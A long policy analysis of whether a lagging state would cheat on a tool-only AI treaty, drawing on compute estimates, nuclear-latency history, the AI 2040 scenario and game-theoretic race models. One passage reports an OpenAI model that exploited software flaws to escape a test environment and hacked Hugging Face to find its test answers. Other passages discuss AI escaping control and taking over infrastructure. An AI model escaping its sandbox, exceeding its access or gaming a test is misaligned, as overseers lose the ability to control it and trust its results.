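Suppose China and the United States each put 5 per cent of their AI compute into a single training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. China has the equivalent of roughly two million H100 chips, and the United States has about seven times as much. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, China would need nine or ten months and the United States about six weeks. This estimate ignores differences in method and the difficulty of connecting so many chips, but it shows why a large legal stock of compute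 would matter in a breakout.

The closest parallel is nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly from a legal civilian industry. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting the fissile material, and the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has studied states that have this ability but stop short of building a weapon. Lodgaard, reviewing Fuhrmann's book, counts 13 countries that could make fissile material only in laboratory quantities, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten that built weapons. Japan is among the states that could build a bomb but have not, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build a crude one within a year.

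Latency can help keep a ban in place. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways a state without a bomb can deter others. It can threaten to build one if provoked, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser made the first kind of threat in 1961, when he said his country would acquire atomic weapons if Israel did. A leading state with plenty of legal compute could similarly warn that it would answer a banned AI project with a bigger one, and it could make that threat credible without breaking the treaty.

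The same capability can also provoke the rivalry it is supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* finds that nuclear latency strengthens deterrence but also triggers conflict and arms races. A 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy tried to deal with this by spreading the plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar ones, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage", as quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*. Compute is distributed far less evenly today. If the leader has seven times as much, its threat to respond is strong, but its promise not to move first reassures other countries less.

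A breakout in AI could also be faster than a nuclear one. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990, after a decade of building up its nuclear industry, and hoped to have a bomb by the following April. It lost the Gulf War before then, and Fuhrmann thinks a few more months might not have been enough. A leader in AI would already have the chips. It might also have stored copies of general agents, which would be more like having a finished bomb than an enrichment plant.

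### Data, engineers and money

A state can copy data in hours, but most data from narrow tools would be little use for training a general agent. Tumour images and traffic recordings, for example, teach a model little beyond those subjects. Coding tools are an exception, because their logs record how people break a long task into steps and recover from mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, which gives some idea of how much material a popular product can generate. The study used methods designed to protect users' privacy, which a government in a breakout might care less about.

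Engineers can change projects within weeks. Those who train large models for biology or weather forecasting know how to keep thousands of chips working together and diagnose failed training runs, and building a general agent would take much the same skills. In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude did more work per instruction for those who knew more about the subject. If a treaty banned such agents, engineers would also have to carry out those decisions themselves, so it would matter more how many experienced engineers a country had. Some of these engineers' knowledge would go out of date during a long treaty, particularly one that also restricted research on general models.

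Money is the most flexible resource but one of the slowest to take effect. A company that earns billions from tools can quickly move its budget to general agents, but must then wait for chips, buildings and electricity. A lagging state may not be able to buy the best chips, but its government can pay for a general agent out of taxes, so it does not need a profitable tool industry first.

### What DeepMind's early lead was worth

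DeepMind's history is a reason to doubt that success with narrow systems leads to success with general ones. Its AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A year later AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and by 2020 AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of proteins very accurately. No other laboratory had a comparable record. Yet OpenAI took the early lead in large language models, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, even though other researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind both.

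AlphaZero could learn from millions of games because the rules were fixed and every game had a clear result. Ordinary text offers neither, so AlphaZero's particular skill was little help in building a chatbot. Google later caught up by drawing on chips, staff, data and money that it could move between projects. Some of the older methods became useful when developers began to train language models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, but by then other laboratories were using those methods too. This is one company's experience in an open market where ideas spread easily, and a state that kept its methods secret might retain more of the benefit.

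A lead in tools that improve AI development, such as coding assistants and automated search for algorithms, is the most likely to become a lead in building general agents. On present evidence, though, the versions that a strict treaty would permit give modest gains. A lead in chip-design tools carries over more slowly, and only for a country that can get its designs manufactured. A lead in tools for medicine, driving or games hardly carries over at all, except through the chips, engineers and income behind those tools.

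A leader's advantage in a race after the treaty would therefore come mainly from its compute and any general agents it had kept. This weakens the defection argument in one respect, because a lagging state could not expect to catch up by openly racing a country with several times as many chips. It would need to make substantial progress in secret before the leader responded.

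## What could a lagging state gain by secretly building a general agent?

Secretly building a banned general agent would help a lagging state only if the agent made up for the leader's better tools. The state would need enough compute, enough time before anyone discovered the project, and control over the agent once it was running.

The most detailed attempt to estimate the chances is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the non-profit AI Futures Project. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it, people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

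Plan A, a managed pause, would allow much more than a tool-only treaty. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Companies would keep building general agents under a ceiling that both governments raised together. They would stop in the mid-2030s, when the agents were about as capable as the best human experts, and spend the next several years using them to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

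### How an agent could close the gap

A lagging state that tried to catch up one field at a time would have to match the leader's specialists and data in drug design, cyber defence, military logistics and many other fields. With a general agent, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed and put them to work in all these fields at once. Some copies could write better versions of the permitted tools.

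The agent could also speed up research. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are hard to attack because they are hard to find, so a government with much better sensors might threaten a deterrent its rival had relied on for decades.

Some military gains would come faster than others. An agent that found flaws in a rival's software could be useful within days, but the state would still have to manufacture a new sensor, test it and deploy it at sea. A lagging state might therefore catch up in weapons years after it caught up in research.

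Some governments may expect far more than parity. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". An older study from Georgetown University's CSET, *China's Advanced AI Research*, attributes a similar hope to China's 2017 AI plan. The plan sought a first-mover advantage, which in AI would mean a growing lead, because AI is expected to help build better versions of itself. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes AGI as a top priority for the Communist Party's technology planners and expects success to close the gap with American firms.

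Outsiders' readings of Chinese policy may be wrong. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario thinks Chinese leaders see AI much as the US government does, as only an important economic and military technology. If so, they would have less reason to risk a treaty for it.

### Which states could attempt it

China is the obvious candidate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips (with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's total. Chinese companies rent some of this compute through the cloud, and that portion would be a poor basis for a secret project because somebody else runs the machines.

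A country with fewer chips can partly make up for it by putting a larger share of them into one project. In an analysis for its earlier scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. The scenario imagined China pooling about two-thirds of its compute in one project. That would be possible in an open race, but a covert project could use only the chips that inspectors had missed.

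Most other countries are too far behind to try. Alexander even says that no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI. In Plan A, the others eventually join as observers. They have little say over the rules, but in return for obeying them they get access to the AI systems, a share of the wealth and data centres on their territory.

Lagging states could refuse to join the treaty, but Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint American and Chinese control, so a country that stayed out would struggle to get more. They could also ask for concessions in return for joining. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so either could ask for much more than a country that only buys chips.

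*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, about a plan in which the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new data centres without attacking its territory. Mongolia and Canada would gain investment, but would also be accepting targets on their soil. When a reader objected that Mongolia's electricity grid was too small, one of the authors replied that builders would also put up power stations.

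A middle power can also weaken a treaty without hiding anything. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method, with the approval of a lenient regulator. The company's model seems smarter, though tests don't clearly show it. By the time American officials raise the matter with Indian officials, companies elsewhere have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The participant doubted that governments could slow research more than twofold in this way, and expected the countries most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

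### Starting from an existing model

A covert project could improve an existing model, which usually takes much less compute than training a new one. Anyone can already download a general agent such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no treaty could recall every copy. Under a rollback, a state would break the treaty just by keeping such a model. Under a cap, it could legally keep the model but not train it beyond the permitted level.

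Plan A would require companies to publish their research. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a reader worried that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Under a tool-only treaty, research on permitted tools could have the same effect if its methods also worked on general models.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose China hid 30,000 H100-equivalents from inspectors, about 1.5 per cent of the roughly two million it had at the end of 2025. Those chips could run between 1,200 and 12,000 copies of a GPT-4-class model at the speed people process text, based on Aguirre's rough figures and assuming the chips operate at 40 per cent of their top speed. Newer agents that reason at length would need more compute per copy, so the same chips could run fewer of them.

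A secretly built general agent might give a lagging state a valuable research staff if every other country had obeyed a rollback and given up its agents. Under a cap it would be of little use, because the leader would still be legally running many more copies of an agent at least as good. To gain much, the lagging state would have to improve its model substantially, which takes compute and time.

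### How much compute, and how long?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of the world's existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, because most are in enormous data centres and the rest appear in manufacturers' sales records. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

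In one branch of the scenario, China cheats anyway. One of the authors told a reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion that the covert project in this branch has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about 0.25 per cent of the world total.

This fits the estimate for traced chips reasonably well. If China still had an eighth of the world's compute in 2029, it would have 25 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 per cent of that is 375,000. The number is also believable given that smugglers had already brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). But those smugglers only had to evade American export controls, whereas a treaty might put foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres.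 Even a project three times as large as the one in the scenario would have less than 1 per cent of the world's compute.

A covert project would progress slowly because progress depends heavily on compute, and it would have very little. In the forecast of an unrestricted race, superintelligence arrives in 2031. If a pause began in 2030, a covert project would apparently need until about 2044 to finish what looks like one year's work. If progress were simply proportional to compute, a year's research on 100 million chips would take 200 years on 500,000. The estimated time is much shorter because no single company in the race would have all 100 million chips, and a covert project could learn from everyone else's published work. Alexander puts it at somewhere over a decade.

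The authors also expect detection to improve, with reliable lie detectors invented in the 2030s. They give a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and conclude that it would not be worth attempting. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Whether such odds are too low to justify an attempt depends on what the government stands to win and lose.

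The same reader objected that China would gain even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down. That gives China a reason to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, since it would get the slowdown without cheating and might lose it if the United States discovered the project and left the deal.

### If everyone else has stopped

The estimate of less than 10 per cent applies to a world in which legal AI keeps improving. In that world, companies with hundreds of times as much compute as the covert project are openly building general agents, and Kokotajlo does not think a project using smuggled chips could keep pace with them.

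A tool-only treaty would remove those competitors. One of the scenario's authors made this point in the AI Futures Project's discussion, after a reader proposed dismantling the world's chip industry as part of a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S. The author said a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a real one under Plan S. In the author's hypothetical example, negotiations over restarting AI drag on until 2040, by which time the covert project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research completely.

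That illustration does not require rapid progress. A hundredfold gain over ten years amounts to less than 60 per cent a year, while the MIRI draft cites a threefold gain every year under present conditions. The author did not claim to know which plan was safer overall, and said it was not obvious how such a situation would turn out.

Under a tool-only treaty, a lagging state would also have to reach only the level at which the leader stopped, whereas under Plan A it would have to overtake agents that improve every year until the mid-2030s. With 500,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a covert project could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months. With 30,000, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, in a little over three months. One large training run does not guarantee a leading agent, because developers also need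 good data and many smaller experiments. But a project that seems far too small to compete with Plan A's legal industry could exceed a strict treaty's limits within a few months.

A lagging state would probably have a stronger motive to cheat, too, if a tool-only treaty let the leader keep its methods secret. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and the plan would enforce a tie. Kokotajlo wants other countries to be able to catch up with the frontier, and expects open research to make that happen. A treaty that protected the leader's secrets would offer a lagging state neither an enforced tie nor a chance to catch up through open research.

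The reader who had proposed the shutdown disagreed that it would make covert projects more dangerous. The reader argued that under Plan A, a state that secretly built a smarter AI could connect it to existing huge data centres, robot factories and drones. Without these, the state would have to build them first, and other countries would notice and probably bomb the sites. The reader also understood that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for a project that needed more than ten years.

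A tool-only treaty might be worse than either plan in this respect. Like a shutdown, it would stop rivals from having strong general agents, but it would leave in place the data centres, automated factories and military drones that a covert agent could use. A low cap on compute would reduce this danger by leaving less legal hardware for a covert agent to take over.

All these estimates assume that powerful AI will keep needing many chips. Another participant in the discussion thought researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Someone else replied that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on a lot of compute, so small groups are unlikely to make such a discovery. If they did, inspectors would learn very little from counting chips, and the American and Chinese governments could each run a banned system without the other knowing.

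### Would the builder control the agent?

Even a successful covert project might not make its government more powerful. Aguirre argues in the essay *Control Inversion* that the superintelligent agents companies are racing to build "would absorb power, not grant it". An agent that pursued its own goals would use the chips, data and authority its owner gave it to advance those goals. The lagging state would then have risked discovery and retaliation to build something that threatened its own government as much as the leading state's.

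In Rodriguez and Cox's interview, Kokotajlo compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own bombs are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who made them. There has been at least one small example of a system escaping control. Rodriguez and Cox recount that an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test.

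A covert project would have particular trouble with this because it could not ask outside experts to examine its agent, and Kokotajlo worries most about failures that stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. But a project short of compute would move slowly, so it would have more time to study each version than companies in an open race.

Aguirre's argument is about superintelligence, but a lagging state might settle for a less capable agent. Plan A assumes that people can safely use agents as capable as top human experts if they keep them in secure data centres under constant watch. Secretly building such an agent would give a state little advantage under Plan A, because everyone would have them, but if other states obeyed a tool-only treaty, that state might be the only one with such an agent.

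Fear of losing control might still deter governments from secret projects. The reader who favoured the shutdown thought that neither the United States nor China would want to attempt one if both were frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then break it. Each could still gain power by going slightly beyond whatever the treaty allowed, and the country that cheated would get all of the advantage while every country shared the added danger. This reply is convincing for small breaches, but much less so for a government that expects any agent above the limit to escape, because that government would see no advantage in building one.

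A desperate government may not expect that, or may not care enough. Its own engineers might be more confident than foreign critics, and it might attribute the critics' warnings to the leading state's wish to stay ahead. The people who decide may also have more to lose from a treaty than their country does. One reader pointed out that a treaty could make ordinary Chinese people richer while reducing the power of the Communist Party leaders who would choose whether to cheat.

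People who take the danger seriously accept large risks when the alternatives look worse. Kokotajlo gives Plan A roughly a 15 per cent chance of ending in total catastrophe and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but still recommends it. A government that expected the leading state to dominate it permanently could defend a covert project with the same reasoning, even if the chance of catastrophe were much higher.

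## When does a lagging state do better by cheating?

A lagging state gains by cheating if a better chance of coming first matters more to it than the added risk of catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing AI agreements through the chips themselves, uses this comparison to determine whether either side would defect. Several groups have used game theory to work out when cheating is worthwhile.

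Their models all describe races to build AGI or superintelligence, not tool-only treaties, and cheating in them means racing while the other side holds back. The models can still show what the temptation to cheat depends on, and where a lead in permitted tools would affect it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The simplest model comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries that each choose between a cautious AI programme and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs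 by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

If the other country is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would probably fail unless something changed the payoffs. If *c* is larger than the gain, each country does best by matching the other's choice, so a treaty can last as long as each believes the other is keeping it. With *x* = 0.25 and *A* − *B* = 100, for example, the gain is 25, so the shared cost *c* would have to be above 25.

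*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence has this more hopeful structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's military. The paper argues that a system that powerful would be just as dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it. A race could also provoke a war, and even a successful project might give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. A state that cares most about its survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only because it expected the other state to.

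Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification does not need to be perfect. Payoffs of the size they use might be 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other state races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

But this example gives both states the same payoff of 10 for restraint, whereas under the defection argument a treaty would not be equally good for both. If the leader's better tools reduced the lagging state's payoff from 10 to 3, the lagging state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that the leader would comply before it showed restraint itself. If the payoff fell below 2, it would race even if it fully trusted the leader. Greater trust could therefore be enough to keep the leader in a treaty that is still a bad bargain for the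 lagging state.

### A model with a leader and a lagging state

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of the two states a head start. They set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. (Two of them, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) Each state either races or pauses, and the result depends on five quantities:

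- Δ is the capability gap, which combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if the states are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them caused the disaster, and it can be greater than 1.
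- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins, and if it is large, luck matters more.
- *s* is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of such a disaster at 10 per cent or higher.

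The model treats a pause as development with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them, probably the leader, eventually wins without a catastrophe. Under a tool-only treaty, nobody would build superintelligence, but the leader would probably stay ahead in the permitted tools. The model therefore fits such a treaty only if winning under a mutual pause is taken to mean lasting superiority in those tools.

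Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than it fears losing control. In Trust, each prefers a mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

Subversion is the closest of the four to the defection argument. The leader pauses even though the lagging state is racing, because the leader is fairly likely to win anyway and racing as well would increase the chance of a catastrophe. The lagging state races to take advantage of the leader's caution, because it is unlikely to win if both are careful.

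### When the lagging state would comply

If the leader pauses, the lagging state will pause too only if

C ≥ [W / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_win − 1.

P_win is the leader's chance of winning if both states pause, and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). B equals (1 − *s*)/σ and measures how much racing helps. A state that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 gains 0.15 in effective capability. This gain matters more when σ is small, because small differences in capability then decide the race.

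The formula comes from comparing the gain from racing with the possible loss. Racing raises the lagging state's chance of winning, and each unit of added probability is worth W. But if the state wins by racing, it has a probability of 1 − *s* of losing control, which would make its payoff −C instead of 1, a drop of 1 + C. The product (1 − e^(−B)) × P_win is the share of a racing state's chance of winning that it owes to racing. Multiplying this by W gives the benefit of racing for each unit of that chance, and dividing by 1 − *s* gives the largest drop that would still be worth risking. Subtracting 1 from that drop, 1 + C, gives C.

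Roussel and colleagues present their results as maps of the four worlds, so the figures below come from putting sample values into their formulas. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for real states.

If Δ and σ are both 0.2 and W is 1, then B is 0.75 and P_win is 0.73, so the lagging state has a 27 per cent chance of winning if both states pause. If it races alone, its chance rises to 44 per cent, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent of that, or about 6.6 per cent. The lagging state complies only if C is at least 1.57. Losing is worth 0 when W is 1, so the lagging state must see the gap between defeat and catastrophe as more than one and a half times the gap between victory and defeat.

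The leader will pause at a lower value of C than the lagging state. It pauses even against a racing rival if C ≥ [*s*W / (1 − *s*)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P_win) − 1, which comes to 0.70. Subversion therefore occurs when C is at least 0.70 but below 1.57. Below 0.70 both states race, and from 1.57 upwards both pause. The table shows how these limits change.

| Sample values | C at which the lagging state joins a pause | C at which the leader pauses against a racing rival | World between the two |
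|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.2, W = 1 | 1.57 | 0.70 | Subversion |
| Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.2, W = 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.19 | Subversion |
| Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 | 3.56 | 1.35 | Subversion |
| Δ = 0, σ = 0.2, W = 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 | Trust |

Greater certainty about how to build superintelligence makes cheating much more attractive, because halving σ more than doubles the fear needed to keep the lagging state in the treaty. When the two states are equal, as in the last row, neither would cheat on a partner it trusted once C reached 0.76, but each would join a race if it expected one. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, Subversion replaces Trust when the gap Δ passes about 0.12. China is only months behind the United States in general AI, but there is no accepted way to convert months into values of Δ, so the pair might be on either side of that threshold.

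### A lead in tools and the winner's advantage

A lead in permitted tools affects the result through W. If the treaty allows tools that can decide a conflict, such as software for cyberattacks or drone warfare, coming second under the treaty may be nearly as bad as losing an open race, and W stays high. If second place is more tolerable, W is lower, and the lagging state needs less fear of catastrophe to stay in the treaty. In the example, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the lagging state's threshold. One way to reduce W is to share technology. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard gives up another technology.

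Roussel and colleagues use a single W, but a tool-only treaty would involve two. One is the disadvantage of being second in tools while the treaty lasts, and the other is the disadvantage of being second to a superintelligence if the treaty collapses. Suppose the disadvantage after a collapse is 1 and a failed attempt to cheat ends the treaty. If Δ and σ are both 0.2, the lagging state would comply as long as its disadvantage in tools stayed below about 0.86, even if it thought losing control was no worse than losing the race, because a fairly small improvement in its position under the treaty gives it something to lose by cheating.

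W is close to 1 only if winning is decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it would be. If AI improves gradually, a state may need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Such a lead would be hard to build and keep, because foreign governments can steal models from today's AI companies, and a state that feared domination might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. Military strength may also depend on manufacturing large numbers of weapons. An extremely fast run of AI improvements could produce a big lead, but it would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, in which case no state would win.

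These arguments make cheating less attractive to a lagging state that wants to dominate the leader, because it would have to get far ahead and stay there. They apply less to a state that only wants parity. But they also suggest that the leader's advantage in tools would be less secure, which reduces the grievance behind the argument for defecting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states show restraint, 2 if both race, and 0 if it shows restraint while its rival races. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, racing still never does worse than restraint under the revised payoffs. It does equally well against a restrained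 rival and better against a racing one. Mutual restraint is only barely stable, because a state that switched to racing would neither gain nor lose. Their case also relies on a claim that the payoffs don't capture, that a state's restraint makes its rivals less likely to race.

### How far behind, and who knows it?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger gap makes the lagging state harder to satisfy, because the threshold rises with the leader's chance of winning. Other models suggest that a state far behind may give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. This result does not cover the most worrying case, a capable state with a bitter rival.

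The conflict is smaller than it looks. A state far behind has little to gain by racing, because it is unlikely to win, but it is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues' threshold depends only on the ratio between that gain and that risk, and their model leaves out the expense of a secret project and any punishment for it. With C at 1, σ at 0.2 and W at 1, cheating is worth about 4 per cent of a safe win to a state that is 0.2 behind, and about 0.3 per cent to one that is 1.0 behind. Even a small penalty would deter the weaker state. States that are clearly behind but still have a realistic chance of winning are therefore likely to be the most tempted to cheat.

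What states know about the gap also matters. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using an earlier model in which each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions and the highest score wins. They found that information can increase the danger. For two bitter rivals, when capability and precautions matter about equally, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither knows even its own capability, and 67 per cent if both know each other's capability as well as their own. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Both risks are high partly because losing to a bitter rival is as bad as a disaster in this model, which corresponds to setting C at zero.

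Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model and found that information can make the race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close take more risks. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive small differences in capability are. In one set of simulations between hostile states, public knowledge became the more dangerous condition when decisiveness (1/σ) passed 6. In the table above, decisiveness is 5 at σ = 0.2, just below that threshold, and 10 at σ = 0.1, well above it.

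Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical examples to show how much a state's beliefs can matter. In 1957 the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because its Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four, so it had been wrong to think it was the lagging state. The researchers contrast this with countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons but see no point in racing because they know they are far behind the nuclear powers. North Korea, which is weak but extremely hostile to its rivals, built them anyway.

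Inspectors under a tool-only treaty would reveal states' capabilities as well as violations. That might discourage a lagging state from cheating if it learned it was too far behind to catch up, but could tempt it to cheat if it learned it was nearly level with the leader.

### One decision, two players and a shared fear

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including that states in their model choose only once, whereas a government under a treaty could reconsider every year. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. Countries can then remain cautious even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because an immediate gain from accelerating may not make up for lower earnings later.

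Suppose a state would make a net gain of 15 by accelerating if AGI arrived in the current round, and each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the state must earn 15 more per round from caution than from accelerating alone for caution to be as good a choice. If the chance is one in ten, 1.7 more per round is enough. Income from permitted tools could make up this difference, provided that the state would risk losing it by cheating. But a lagging state with poor tools would earn less from them, so it would have less reason to wait.

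Repeated choices do not always help states cooperate. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race in which each state also chooses when to act, to explain why the United States and China are investing faster despite acknowledging the danger of catastrophe. A treaty's stability could also change over time as methods improve and the gap between the states widens or narrows.

Adding more states probably makes cheating more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two fully informed rivals to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent under the same conditions as before. Roussel and colleagues expect the same pattern in their own model. If several other countries might cheat, one country's restraint does less to prevent a catastrophe, and that country still suffers the harm of coming second. A government's interests can also differ from its country's. Roussel and colleagues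 note that an American government facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

The most doubtful assumption is that both governments have the same estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. If China is the lagging state, whether it stays in the treaty depends on how much its own government fears losing control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) allows for signatories with stronger or weaker beliefs, but then assumes that they consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. That may be reasonable for states that sign willingly, but less so for a state that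 signs under pressure or to slow its rival.

If the two estimates differ, Subversion becomes more likely. In the example with W at 1, Subversion requires only that the leader's C be above 0.70 and the lagging state's C be below 1.57. A leader frightened enough to propose a treaty could easily meet the first condition while a more confident rival met the second.

Governments may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the lagging state's engineers believe that racing carries a 5 per cent risk of losing control, rather than 15 per cent, but gives the same advantage in speed. The value of C needed to keep their government in the treaty then rises from 1.57 to about 6.7. That government could agree with the leader about how bad a catastrophe would be and still decide to cheat.

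## Why might a lagging state distrust the leader's promises?

A lagging state that signed a tool-only treaty would depend on the leader's behavior for years. Even if the leader sincerely promised it a fair share of the benefits, the leader might have good reason to offer less once better tools had made it stronger. A lagging state that expects this may break the treaty early, while a breach still has a reasonable chance of working. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep its promise.

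The idea comes from research on the causes of war, so applying it to AI treaties is an inference. The parallel is fairly close if a breach would harm both sides but might give the lagging state something it could not get by complying.

### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fight, given that war is expensive and they could have agreed beforehand to whatever division of territory or power it produces. He finds two explanations convincing. One is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not, and can gain by bluffing. The other is the commitment problem.

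In Fearon's model, a commitment problem can arise even when both governments know each other's strength and motives perfectly. The rising state would like to buy off the declining one by promising to be moderate in future, but nobody can enforce the promise, and the rising state can safely demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if it does not expect an attack, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept". A lagging state under a tool-only treaty could similarly fear that the leader would dictate terms on trade, chips or disputed territory.

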